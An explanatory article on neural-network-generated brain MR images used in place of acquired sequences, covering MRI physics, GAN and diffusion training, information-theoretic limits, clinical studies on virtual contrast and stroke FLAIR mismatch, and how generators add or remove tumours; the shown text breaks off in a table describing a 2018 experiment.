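# Safety and reliability of synthetic MR images used in place of acquired brain scans

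## What a synthetic brain MR image is and why it might replace a scan

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces pictures of the brain from radio signals that hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, give off inside a strong magnetic field. One examination usually contains several sequences, or separate measurements with different timing, and each shows the same tissue with different brightness. Radiologists read them side by side. A synthetic MR image is an image of a sequence that the scanner did not run in that patient. Software, in most current work a neural network trained on scans from earlier patients, computes it from the images the scanner did acquire.

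If a radiologist can read a synthetic image in place of the acquired one, the patient spends less time in the scanner or avoids an injection. The substitution does harm if the synthetic image lacks a tumour that the acquired image would have shown, or contains one that the patient does not have, and there may be no visible sign of the error.

### What the sequences show

Two properties of tissue, T1 and T2, account for most of the differences between sequences. After a radio pulse tips the nuclei out of line with the magnetic field, T1 describes how long they take to realign, and T2, which is shorter, describes how long their signals take to fall out of step with one another. The operator controls which property dominates the image by choosing how often to repeat the pulse and how long to wait before recording the signal. In one of the brain scan datasets used in *Image Synthesis in Multi-Contrast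 MRI with Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dar, Yurt and colleagues, 2018), the T1 sequence repeated the pulse every 14 milliseconds and recorded the signal after 7.7 milliseconds, while the T2 sequence repeated it every 7,730 milliseconds and recorded after 80.

Other sequences add a step. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) first inverts the magnetization of the nuclei, then measures when the signal from brain fluid passes through zero. STIR (short tau inversion recovery) does the same for fat. Diffusion imaging uses magnetic gradients that suppress the signal from freely moving water. For a contrast-enhanced T1 image, staff inject an agent containing the metal gadolinium, which brightens nearby water by shortening its T1.

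| Sequence | Appearance | A disease it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | White matter brighter than grey matter, fluid dark | Alzheimer's disease, through shrinkage of the hippocampus |
| T2 | Fluid and waterlogged tissue bright | Glioma, a tumour of the brain's supporting cells, with the swelling around it |
| FLAIR | Like T2, but with the fluid in and around the brain dark | Multiple sclerosis, whose lesions often lie right beside the fluid-filled ventricles |
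| STIR | Fat dark, waterlogged tissue bright | Optic neuritis, since the optic nerve runs through the fat behind the eye |
| Diffusion | Tissue in which water moves less freely bright | Acute ischaemic stroke, within the first hours |
| Contrast-enhanced T1 | Bright where the blood-brain barrier leaks | Metastases, i.e. tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere |

All six images show the same anatomy, with the folds of the cortex and the edges of the ventricles in the same place whichever sequence the scanner runs. Converting one sequence to another is conceivable only because of this overlap.

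### How a network turns one sequence into another

Most work on synthetic brain images has used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training collection rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the networks to counterfeiters and police, each forced to improve by the other. They also proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this contest has a single optimum, at which the generated images follow the same statistical distribution as the real ones and the discriminator assigns every image a probability of one half. This result applies to the images as a collection and does not guarantee that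 any one of them is correct. When a GAN invents faces or handwritten digits, there is no particular original that each image has to match.

For a patient's scan there is. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, gave both networks an input image to work from. Their method, pix2pix, became a template for paired training, in which input and target come from the same patients. With T1 as the input and T2 as the target it runs as follows:

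1. Researchers collect T1 and T2 images of the same patients and align them, so that each voxel (a pixel with depth) covers the same tissue in both.
2. The generator receives a T1 slice and puts out a candidate T2 slice.
3. The discriminator receives the T1 slice together with either the acquired T2 slice or the candidate, and returns the probability that the pair is genuine.
4. An update to the discriminator raises this probability for acquired pairs and lowers it for generated ones.
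5. An update to the generator raises the discriminator's probability for the candidate, and also moves the candidate closer, voxel by voxel, to the acquired T2 slice.
6. After many rounds the discriminator has served its purpose. In the clinic the generator runs alone, on a patient for whom no T2 image exists.

Written as one objective, with $x$ the input image, $y$ the acquired target, $G$ the generator and $D$ the discriminator, this is

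$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x,G(x)))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert y-G(x)\rVert_1\big]$$

The logarithmic terms represent the competition between the two networks. The term after $\lambda$ is the absolute difference between the synthetic and acquired images, and $\lambda$ is its weight, which was 100 in the pix2pix experiments.

Both parts are necessary. A network that minimises squared error alone produces blurred images, because when several outputs are plausible, their average gives the lowest expected error. If the edge of a lesion could lie in either of two places, the network produces a grey smear between them. Minimising absolute error instead reduces the blur but does not remove it. A discriminator penalises blur because acquired images are sharp, which pushes the generator towards one definite version. The same pressure can make a GAN add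 findings that are not there.

Isola and colleagues tested each part of the training loss on street scenes generated from maps of labelled regions, scoring each version by the share of pixels that a separate recognition program classified correctly. Absolute error alone scored 42%, the adversarial part alone 57% and the combination 66%, compared with 80% for real photographs. When the discriminator did not see the input, the adversarial part alone scored 22%, and the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever input it received. Realism alone therefore does not ensure that an output matches its input. The researchers also added randomness to make the generator vary its outputs, but the outputs hardly changed. This means a pix2pix model gives essentially one image per patient, with no indication of how many other images would have fitted the input equally well.

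Dar and colleagues applied the approach to brain MRI, converting between T1 and T2 images from 96 mostly healthy people and 28 patients with visible lesions. Feeding the generator three neighbouring slices instead of one gave nearly the best results they could obtain, and the GAN produced better images than two earlier methods, one based on random forests and one on a conventional neural network. The study tested image synthesis, not diagnosis, and the patients with lesions supplied only 404 test slices for each sequence.

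Paired training needs well-aligned images of both sequences from every patient, but many hospital archives hold T1 images of some patients and T2 images of others. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) describes CycleGAN, a method for such collections. The discriminator alone is not enough to guide the generator when there is no acquired target to compare against. A sufficiently large network could turn each patient's T1 image into a realistic T2 image of someone else, and the discriminator would not detect the mismatch.

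CycleGAN narrows the choice with a second generator that works in the opposite direction. One network, $G$, converts T1 to T2, the other, $F$, converts T2 to T1, and the training penalises any difference between an image and its version after the round trip:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big]$$

This compares the patient's T1 image with a reconstructed T1 image. It never compares the synthetic T2 image with that patient's acquired T2 image, which is a serious weakness if the radiologist will read the synthetic one. The method has spread despite this. Ali, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *The role of generative adversarial networks in brain MRI*, reviewed 139 studies published up to September 2021 and found that CycleGAN was the most common named type, with 12 studies, ahead of conditional GANs with eight. The studies covered many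 uses besides conversion between sequences, and only seven reported an external evaluation by human experts.

Diffusion models dispense with the discriminator. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), as the paper of that name (2020) called them, start from an acquired image and add a little random noise at each of many steps,

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon$$

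where $\varepsilon$ is the fresh noise and $\beta_t$ a small number fixed in advance. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes the other half of the method: a network learns to reverse this process, so that it can begin with noise and work back to an image. For conversion between sequences the network also receives the patient's acquired images. Such models avoid two known weaknesses of GANs that *Diffusion Models for Neuroimaging Data Augmentation* names, unstable training and mode collapse (nearly identical outputs for different inputs). In exchange they need many passes through the network per image, and different starting noise can give a different image of the same patient.

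Diffusion models have spread since 2023. *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) cites two from that year that convert medical images, including CoLa-Diff, which was built for MRI. Most published studies still use GANs. The review *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* includes 160 studies of synthetic medical images of all kinds, of which 119 used GANs and 28 used diffusion models, though diffusion models became more visible in recent years.

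### Three things called synthetic MRI

The phrase "synthetic MRI" has an older meaning that involves no generative network. SyMRI, a commercial program, computes images from measured tissue properties by means of the equations of MR physics. Von Hessling, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Image Quality and Reader Variability in 3D Synthetic Brain MRI*, describe the version in use at a hospital in Lucerne. A single sequence takes five readings in each cycle, about one second apart, with a preparatory pulse before the first reading and an inversion pulse after it. The last four readings give T1, and the change between the first and the fifth gives T2. Once the program knows T1, T2 and the density of hydrogen nuclei (PD) in a voxel, it can calculate how bright that voxel would have been under other timings. For the simplest type of sequence the formula is

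$$S \propto PD\,\big(1-e^{-TR/T_1}\big)\,e^{-TE/T_2}$$

where $TR$ is the interval between pulses and $TE$ the delay before recording. Short values of both give a T1 image and long values a T2 image, and a similar formula yields FLAIR.

Every voxel of a SyMRI image is computed from a measurement of that voxel in that patient. The errors come from physics that the formula leaves out, such as flowing blood or voxels that contain both tissue and fluid, rather than from patterns learned from other patients' scans. Even so, the three readers in Lucerne agreed fully on which patients had bright white-matter spots when they read conventional images, but poorly when they read the computed ones.

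From here on, "synthetic image" means an image that a network generates from other sequences. Such images don't fit neatly into the usual classifications. Chang and Cook (2022), in *Benefits and Dangers of Synthetic Data for Radiology AI*, a post for the American College of Radiology, reserve "synthetic MRI" for images computed from maps of tissue properties and place GANs under purely synthetic data, which belong to no real patient. A T2 image that a GAN generates from a patient's T1 image falls between these two categories. It represents that patient, and a doctor may use it to decide on treatment, but part of its content comes from other people's scans.

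Contrast boosting, finally, starts from an image taken after an injection. The patient typically receives a fraction of the usual gadolinium dose, and a network strengthens the faint enhancement until the image resembles one taken at full dose. The method uses a network because multiplying the difference between the images before and after the injection would also amplify noise and the effects of small movements. Since the agent has reached the patient's brain, a leaking lesion can leave some trace in the input. Virtual contrast made without an injection has no such trace to work from, so evidence for one method should not count as evidence for the other.

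### Why anyone would leave a scan out

The most obvious reason to replace a scan with a synthetic image is to save time. A conventional examination acquires its sequences one after another, and a shorter examination is easier on the patient and lets the hospital scan more people. Von Hessling and colleagues state that their hospital had replaced conventional sequences with an earlier, two-dimensional form of SyMRI for economic reasons.

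Sequences also go missing because a patient could not lie still or the examination ran out of time, and Dar and colleagues give the recovery of missing or corrupted images as a main purpose of their method. When motion has ruined a FLAIR image and the patient has gone home, the alternative to a synthetic image is a repeat visit or no FLAIR image at all. A synthetic image should meet a higher standard when a department drops FLAIR from its protocol to save time, because the department could have acquired a good image instead.

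The reasons for using virtual contrast mostly concern gadolinium. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) for gadoquatrane, the newest agent on the US market, gives warnings that apply to the whole class. Gadolinium agents raise the risk of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis in patients whose kidneys cannot clear the drug. This disease scars the skin, muscle and internal organs and can be fatal. The risk appears highest in acute kidney injury and in chronic kidney disease with a filtration rate below 30 mL/min/1.73 m². Serious allergic reactions also occur, and pregnant women should have the injection only if the imaging is essential and cannot wait.

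Some gadolinium also stays in the body. Bone holds the most, but traces remain in the brain and other organs for months or years. Linear agents, whose molecules hold the metal in an open chain, leave more than macrocyclic ones, which enclose it in a ring. Nobody has established that the deposits in the brain do harm, but the FDA advises doctors to minimise repeated contrast scans. It says that children, pregnant women, people with inflammatory conditions and people who will need many doses over a lifetime may be at higher risk. Someone with multiple sclerosis can belong to several of these groups. The rest of the gadolinium ends up in wastewater. Patients excrete on average 91% of a gadoquatrane dose, chemically unchanged, in their urine within 12 hours, and ordinary sewage treatment removes little of it.

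Gadoquatrane, which Bayer sells as Ambelvist, is an alternative to virtual contrast for lowering the gadolinium dose. The FDA approved it on 12 June 2026 at 0.01 millimoles per kilogram of body weight. Each molecule carries four gadolinium ions, so the patient receives 0.04 millimoles of gadolinium per kilogram, 60% less than the 0.1 in a standard dose of the older macrocyclic agents. Bayer puts the reduction at 20% compared with gadopiclenol, another recent agent, which is given at 0.05. The lower dose suffices because gadoquatrane has a high relaxivity, meaning that each unit of the drug shortens the T1 of surrounding water more strongly.

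The trial supporting gadoquatrane's use in the brain and spine enrolled 305 patients. Each received gadoquatrane and a standard agent in random order, 2 to 14 days apart. Three readers, who did not know which agent had been used, scored how well lesions showed up in the 237 patients with usable images. All three gave higher scores with gadoquatrane than without contrast, but the gain for sharpness of lesion borders ranged from 0.20 to 1.33 points on a four-point scale, depending on the reader. Scores and lesion counts were similar to those for the standard agents, but this comparison was only descriptive, which is weaker evidence than a formal test of equivalence.

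A hospital that wants to reduce gadolinium can now weigh a computed image against one acquired at two-fifths of the standard dose, which records where the agent actually went. The case for computing the image is strongest where any dose is a problem. It is not known whether gadoquatrane leaves less gadolinium in the body than other macrocyclic agents do, and the FDA's *NDA Approval* letter (2026) requires Bayer to study behaviour and cognition in patients who receive at least five doses, with a final report due in April 2029. Patients with severe kidney disease gain least from gadoquatrane, since doctors should still avoid giving it to them unless the information is essential and they cannot get it any other way.

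## Does the input contain what the missing scan would have shown?

Patients with severe kidney disease have the most to gain from virtual contrast made without an injection, but this is also the synthetic image for which the network has the least input information. Training cannot supply the missing measurement. The first thing to check about any substitution is therefore whether the acquired images contain the information the missing scan would have provided, and a hospital can check this before it has seen any synthetic images.

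### A limit that applies to all software

The relevant result from information theory is the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be what the missing scan would have shown in a particular patient, such as whether a lesion enhances. Let $Y$ be the images that the scanner acquired, and $Z$ the synthetic image that the software computes from $Y$. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. In words, an image computed from the input cannot hold more information about the missing scan than the input holds. This is true of networks of any size, and the random noise that a diffusion model starts from makes no difference, since it has no connection to the patient. The one condition is that the software learns about the patient only through $Y$. If it also uses an earlier scan, that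 scan counts as part of $Y$.

Training on thousands of other patients helps only by teaching the network how T1 and T2 brightness usually relate to enhancement, and so how to use the information in $Y$. Where $Y$ does not determine the answer, the network's output reflects what was common in the training data.

Radiologists sometimes see more in a processed image than in the original, and the inequality allows for this. It limits the information in an image, and an image can contain much more than a person can see. Slight differences in brightness spread over three sequences may be invisible to every radiologist until software combines them into one bright spot. So even if a radiologist cannot predict enhancement from a set of images, the information may still be there.

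FDA scientists Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) apply the inequality to medical devices in *Hallucinations in medical devices*. They write that imaging always loses information and that later processing cannot recover a diagnostic detail the device did not measure. When measurements are poor or missing, a network may fill the gaps with patterns from its training data that do not belong to the person in the scanner. It also becomes less stable, so a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. The resulting errors can look plausible to whoever uses the image, and the scientists call such plausible errors hallucinations.

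Granstedt and colleagues advise against generating images when the input and output depend on vastly different physics. Their example is computing a CT scan, which records how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, from a PET scan, which records where a radioactive tracer collects. Many different CT scans would fit the same PET scan, so the training data cannot determine a unique answer. Conversions between MR sequences are less extreme, because every sequence records signals from the same hydrogen nuclei. Virtual contrast without an injection comes closest to the PET example, since no non-contrast sequence directly measures leakage of an injected agent. Granstedt and colleagues give no threshold for how different is too different, so each conversion needs its own evidence.

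They also expect hallucinations when a patient has a disease that was absent from the training data. A substitution can then fail even if the input contains all the necessary information, because the network has had no chance to learn how to use it.

### One hundred patients with the same images

Suppose that 100 patients have non-contrast images that the software cannot tell apart, and that 30 of them have a lesion that would enhance after a contrast injection. Software that always produces the same output from the same input will either show no enhancement in all 100 patients and miss 30 lesions, or show enhancement in all 100 and raise 70 false alarms.

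Varying the answer does not help. If the software shows a lesion in a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the patients, the expected errors are

$$\text{misses} = 30(1-p), \qquad \text{false alarms} = 70p$$

With $p = 0.3$, the synthetic images contain lesions as often as the acquired ones would, but 42 of the 100 patients receive a wrong image, with 21 misses and 21 false alarms. A perfectly trained generative model behaves this way if its outputs vary at random, because its images match the real ones only as a collection. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the optimum for GANs. A network that always shows no lesion makes only 30 errors, but all of them are missed lesions.

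The correct output for these patients is a 30% probability of enhancement. An ordinary synthetic image can't show this probability because it either contains a lesion or doesn't.

Only a further measurement can divide the group. In an invented example, a diffusion scan separates the 100 patients into 40, of whom 27 have an enhancing lesion, and 60, of whom 3 do. Predicting enhancement for the 40 and no enhancement for the 60 gives 3 misses and 13 false alarms. The average uncertainty about each patient falls from 0.88 bits to 0.54.

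### Ranking substitutions by what the scanner measured

By the same reasoning, a synthetic image is generally less safe when the scanner measured less of the information in the missing scan, because the network has to infer more from other patients' scans.

| Substitution | What the scanner measured in this patient | What the software has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based T1, T2 or FLAIR images | T1, T2 and hydrogen density in each voxel | Only the effects that the formula leaves out |
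| STIR from T1 and T2 images | Two brightness values per voxel | Whatever two values cannot determine |
| Contrast boosting of a full-dose image | Enhancement at full strength | The distinction between faint enhancement and noise |
| Virtual contrast from a reduced dose | Enhancement at a fraction of its strength | Enhancement too weak to stand out from noise |
| Virtual contrast without an injection | Tissue changes that often accompany a leaking blood-brain barrier | Whether the barrier leaks at all |

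Neighbouring rows can change places, depending on the dose and the lesion.

Even physics-based images have limits. In *Lesion assessment in multiple sclerosis*, measurements on computed and conventional FLAIR images agreed very well, and the computed images were accurate in patients with few lesions. *Synthetic MRI for stroke* covered 43 patients with 136 lesions. The radiology readers preferred the computed T1 and T2 images to the conventional ones, but found more noise in the computed FLAIR images and thin bright artefacts, mostly at the edges of the brain tissue. Computed images are also known to be less reliable in brain fluid. *Reliability of Synthetic Brain MRI for Assessment of Ischemic Stroke* reports T1 and T2 values that were close to the reference in brain tissue but clearly inaccurate in the fluid, although this did not affect the diagnosis of old strokes.

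STIR made from T1 and T2 images is a step down, for a reason that the signal formula makes clear. For a basic STIR sequence it is

$$S \propto PD\,\big\lvert 1-2e^{-TI/T_1}+e^{-TR/T_1}\big\rvert\,e^{-TE/T_2}$$

where $TI$ is the wait after the inversion pulse, which the operator sets so that the signal from fat is zero. The brightness depends on three properties of the voxel: hydrogen density, T1 and T2. A T1 image and a T2 image give only two numbers, each a mixture of the same three properties, so different tissues can match on both inputs and still differ on STIR. The network can often settle the matter from the surrounding anatomy, since it has seen the fat behind the eye in every training patient. It has less to go on when the tissue is unusual.

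For images taken after an injection, the dose determines how much information there is. The agent raises the rate at which nearby nuclei realign,

$$\frac{1}{T_1} = \frac{1}{T_{1,0}} + r_1 C$$

with $T_{1,0}$ the value before the injection, $r_1$ the relaxivity of the agent and $C$ its concentration in the tissue. A quarter of the dose gives about a quarter of the concentration and a quarter of the change in rate, while the noise in the image stays the same. A lesion that brightens by eight times the noise level at full dose brightens by only about twice the noise level at a quarter dose. Small lesions suffer most, because they offer few voxels over which to average the noise.

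Without an injection, a model has to predict enhancement from tissue properties that correlate with it. Tissue where the barrier leaks is often swollen or unusually dense with cells, and both affect T1 and T2. More measurements should therefore give better predictions. In AuntMinnie's *ISMRM*, a conference news report, Dennis Thomas of the university hospital in Frankfurt describes a method that predicts enhancement from quantitative maps, which record tissue properties in physical units. Accuracy improved when the researchers used four maps instead of two.

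*Brain tumor enhancement prediction* (2025) describes another approach, in which a network first computes such maps from conventional images and then uses them to classify the tissue. On one glioma dataset the method correctly identified 93% of enhancing tissue and 87% of non-enhancing tissue, and on a second dataset 91% and 81%. By the data processing inequality, maps computed this way can make the information in the conventional images easier to use but cannot add to it. DeepContrast, the subject of Columbia Technology Ventures' *Deep learning-based contrast-free MRI enhancement for safer imaging*, uses even less input, predicting enhancement from a single T1 scan taken before any injection.

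### How much non-contrast images reveal about enhancement

The inequality also implies that if a model predicts enhancement with some accuracy, the input must contain enough information to allow that accuracy. A model's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a better model might have succeeded.

The largest test so far comes from Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*. Earlier studies, they note, preserved image quality with four to ten times less contrast agent, but patients still needed an injection. Ruffle and colleagues collected 11,089 examinations of 8,548 patients with brain tumours from ten datasets in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Nigeria. Their networks received only T1, T2 and FLAIR images taken without contrast agent, and produced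 a map of the voxels predicted to enhance rather than a synthetic image. The correct answers came from contrast-enhanced scans, which all the patients had also had.

The researchers set aside 1,109 examinations for testing, 992 of them with enhancing tumour. The best of the three networks detected enhancement in 91.5% of the examinations that had it and correctly ruled it out in 74.4% of those that did not. The second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 66.7% to 82.5%) because only 117 test examinations had no enhancement.

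Eleven radiologists attempted the same task, each with 100 examinations and no clinical history. Across the 564 examinations they covered, they detected 77.6% of the enhancing cases and correctly ruled out enhancement in 65.8% of the others. When several radiologists read the same examination, they all agreed only 56% of the time. Radiologists do not normally do this task, and for 359 of the examinations the "majority vote" was one person's opinion. Still, the network was clearly using information in the images that experienced readers did not.

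Detecting that a tumour enhances somewhere is easier than locating the enhancement. The study measured location with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the true region to 1 for a perfect match, and treated scores below 0.3 as unreliable.

| Tumour type | Enhancing test cases | Dice of 0.3 or more | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 100 | 93% | 0.81 |
| Glioma before surgery | 691 | 76% | 0.57 |
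| Metastases | 70 | 74% | 0.51 |
| Glioma after surgery | 111 | 74% | 0.50 |
| Children's tumours before surgery | 20 | 45% | 0.28 |

The mean Dice score was 0.74 for enhancing regions larger than 10 cm³ but only 0.16 for those under 0.5 cm³, the volume of a ball about 1 cm across.

The researchers sorted the 260 failures by cause. In 105 the enhancing region was smaller than 0.5 cm³, and in 100 the enhancement was atypical, for example faint or an incomplete rim. Another 30 were false alarms, 17 involved changes after surgery and 8 were children's tumours. More training might fix some of the failures on small lesions, since the training set contained few of them and the training method gave them little weight. The atypical cases are more worrying because, if two tumours look alike before the injection and only one enhances, the network has the same problem as the software with the 100 identical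 patients.

Ruffle and colleagues also calculated what their figures would mean if 30% of patients had enhancing tumour. Per 1,000 scans, doctors relying on the network would avoid 546 injections, including 25 in patients whose tumours it missed. There would also be about 179 false alarms, each leading to an injection that the patient would have had anyway under current practice. Per 100 patients, that is between two and three misses and 18 false alarms, compared with the 30 misses or 70 false alarms of software whose input carries no information.

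In the test set, where 89% of examinations showed enhancement, a negative result was correct only 51% of the time. Ruffle and colleagues conclude that the network cannot yet replace contrast-enhanced scans. They suggest using the network to identify patients who should have contrast added to an examination planned without it.

### Judging the age of a stroke from diffusion images

In stroke, a treatment decision can depend on a missing sequence. Thrombolysis, an injection that dissolves the clot blocking an artery, has traditionally been limited to the first 4.5 hours because later treatment carries a greater risk of bleeding in the brain. About 15% of patients have a stroke at an unknown time, for instance during sleep. For them, MRI can indicate how recent the stroke is. The damaged area quickly turns bright on diffusion images but usually takes a few hours to show on FLAIR, so a lesion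 visible on diffusion images but not on FLAIR (a DWI-FLAIR mismatch) suggests that the stroke is still within the time limit. The randomised WAKE-UP trial showed that patients with this pattern benefit from thrombolysis.

A department that drops FLAIR to save time, or loses it because the patient moved, needs the mismatch from somewhere else. Diffusion images are a promising source because of how the scanner makes them. It records one image without diffusion gradients, $S_0$, which is T2-weighted, and one with strong gradients, usually at a setting called $b = 1000$ s/mm². They are related by

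$$S_{1000} = S_0\,e^{-1000\cdot ADC}$$

where $ADC$, the apparent diffusion coefficient in mm²/s, describes how freely water moves. Anyone who has the $b = 1000$ image and the $ADC$ map can therefore work back to the T2-weighted image. A stroke shows on FLAIR because its T2 has lengthened, so the diffusion scan already holds a rough measurement of the relevant property. This makes the substitution much less ambitious than predicting contrast enhancement.

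Benzakoun, Scheldeman and colleagues (2026), in *Automated DWI-FLAIR mismatch assessment in stroke using DWI only*, trained a network on 3,605 examinations to outline the parts of each stroke that would be visible on FLAIR, then tested it on 844 patients from the WAKE-UP trial. A patient with almost no FLAIR-visible area counted as having a mismatch. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with a mismatch above one without, was 0.85 on pre-treatment scans from the training registry and 0.86 in the trial patients. At the chosen cutoff, the network agreed with the expert reading at a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

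The network missed the mismatch in 159 of the 537 patients who had one, and these patients could have lost the chance of thrombolysis. It also reported a mismatch in 38 of the 307 patients without one, who could have received the drug too late. The doctors who enrolled patients in the trial had the acquired FLAIR images. Against the same expert reading, they missed 170 mismatches and reported 27 that were not there, with a kappa of 0.56. The differences between the network and the doctors were not statistically significant. Part of the disagreement evidently arises because a mismatch is hard to judge even with both sequences. The main analysis left out patients whose mismatch could not be assessed, and some of those are the restless patients for whom a substitute would be most useful.

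In *Predicting diffusion-FLAIR mismatch from B1000 and ADC without FLAIR*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their network on 679 patients with strokes larger than 5 mL, from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.92 when they counted only patients in whom FLAIR clearly did or did not show the stroke, but fell to 0.81 when they included the 214 borderline patients with faint or patchy FLAIR changes. Three specialists working from the same diffusion images scored 0.82 without the borderline patients and 0.70 with them. Kim and colleagues recommend the network as support when FLAIR is missing or unusable, not as a direct replacement.

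Other researchers have used a network to generate the whole FLAIR image from the diffusion scan. *Synthetic FLAIR as a Substitute for FLAIR Sequence in Acute Ischemic Stroke* introduced this as a way to shorten the examination, and *Multicenter validation of synthetic FLAIR as a substitute for FLAIR sequence* (2025) describes a larger test in which five readers judged the mismatch without knowing which FLAIR images were real. Doctors already know how to read a synthetic FLAIR image, but it contains no more information about the mismatch than the diffusion images do, and it doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. The network of Benzakoun and colleagues gives the probability that the stroke would be visible on FLAIR at each voxel. Where that probability is near one half, a generated image still shows the tissue as bright, normal or something in between, and a radiologist will read the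 result as a finding.

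## How image generators add structures that are not there

A radiologist who sees a bright spot in a synthetic image cannot tell from the image alone whether it comes from the patient's tissue or from patterns the generator learned from other people's scans. Granstedt and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible errors. They call a hallucination impactful if it makes the device worse at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. Other errors are obvious, or users can trace them to a known fault of the device.

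Whether an error is plausible depends on the person or program using the image. A neuroradiologist may dismiss a spot that would mislead a less experienced doctor or a program that counts lesions. An error that is harmless at first can also cause problems later. Suppose a synthetic FLAIR image of a patient with multiple sclerosis shows 20 real lesions and an invented one, which does not affect treatment. A year later, an acquired FLAIR image shows 21 lesions, all of them real. A radiologist who compares the two counts will miss the new lesion.

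### Why ordinary artefacts are easier to catch

Conventional MRI also produces errors, and some of them resemble disease. In a systematic review, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) cite a standard filter, used with a sequence that shows small bleeds, that can create dots resembling tiny haemorrhages. But these errors have a known cause and tend to look alike from one patient to the next, so radiologists can learn to recognise them. A radiologist who suspects that a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion can also switch the filter off, whereas a synthetic image has no unfiltered version to go back to.

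Granstedt and colleagues use two CT images to illustrate the difference between obvious errors and ones that are hard to detect. One image has streaks because the scanner recorded data from too few angles, and any trained reader notices them. A network produced the other by sharpening a scan whose resolution had been cut by a factor of four. It shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient does not have. These look entirely natural, and a reader can identify them as false only by comparing the image with the original full-resolution scan. A hospital that uses a synthetic image instead of acquiring a sequence has no such reference image for that patient.

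A network that makes fewer serious errors than the method it replaces can still do more harm if radiologists catch fewer of them. In a hypothetical example, a conventional method makes ten serious errors per 1,000 examinations and radiologists catch eight, while a network makes five and they catch one. Two errors reach patients with the conventional method and four with the network.

### Why unpaired training can add a tumour

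Granstedt and colleagues list several technical causes of hallucination, including poor internal encoding of the input and networks that process too small an area of the image at a time. Another is the training loss itself, when it rewards the generator for matching a collection of images. The effect is strongest in unpaired training, where the FLAIR images might come from one hospital and the T1 images from another. The adversarial part of the objective is then

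$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_y[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1-D(G(x)))]$$

where $x$ is a FLAIR image from the input collection, $y$ a T1 image from the target collection and $G(x)$ a synthetic T1 image. Unlike the pix2pix discriminator, $D$ does not receive the input. It therefore cannot penalise the generator for adding a tumour to a healthy brain, since it has no information about that patient. All it can learn is what the T1 images in the target collection look like as a group, and this includes how many of them show a tumour.

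Suppose that 50% of the FLAIR images and 20% of the real T1 images contain a tumour, and that the generator at first preserves every tumour when it converts FLAIR to T1. Half of the synthetic T1 images then contain a tumour. If the real and synthetic images are otherwise indistinguishable, the best discriminator gives an image with a tumour a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.5)$, or 29%, of being real, and an image without one $0.8/(0.8+0.5)$, or 62%. The generator can therefore lower its loss by removing tumours until they are equally common in the real and synthetic T1 images.

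The number of patients affected follows from simple bookkeeping. Let $r$ be the share of all images from which the generator removes a tumour and $a$ the share to which it adds one. An exact match requires

$$0.50 - r + a = 0.20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = 0.30 + a$$

If 50% of the input images show a tumour but only 20% of the output images should, the generator must remove the tumour from at least 30% of all images, which is three out of every five patients who have one. If the percentages are reversed, it must add a tumour to at least 30% of all images, which is three out of every eight healthy patients.

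Collecting the same share of tumour cases in both collections removes this pressure but does not guarantee correct images. If both collections contain 50%, the condition becomes $r = a$, which a generator can also satisfy by removing tumours from some patients' images and adding them to others. The collections may also differ in something nobody checked, such as patients' ages, ventricle size or how many have had surgery.

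CycleGAN's round-trip penalty can fail to prevent this. The second network has to recover the original FLAIR image, tumour included, from the synthetic T1 image, but it can do so from a trace of the missing tumour too faint for a person to see. The penalty is also zero for any change that the second network can reverse. In an extreme case, the generator could add a tumour to every healthy brain and remove the tumour from every diseased one while the second network did the opposite. The penalty would then be zero even though every diagnosis based on the synthetic images would be wrong.

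### The 2018 experiment

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested this effect in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They took 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours, from a public collection of computer-simulated brain scans, and used 1,400 for training and 300 for testing. They trained 11 versions of each of three types of model to convert FLAIR to T1, raising the share of T1 training images with tumours in steps from 0% to 100%. A small classification network, which was right on 80% of the test slices, then classified each synthetic T1 slice as having a tumour or not.

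| Model | Training images | Effect of raising the tumour share |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired, with tumours in half of the FLAIR slices whatever the T1 share | The classifier reported tumours in more and more of the synthetic slices |
| Conditional GAN | Paired, with the same share in both sequences | The classifier's answers were more stable, but the distance from the true T1 slices varied |
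| Absolute error only | Paired, with the same share in both sequences | Little effect, except that the version trained without tumours could not reproduce them |

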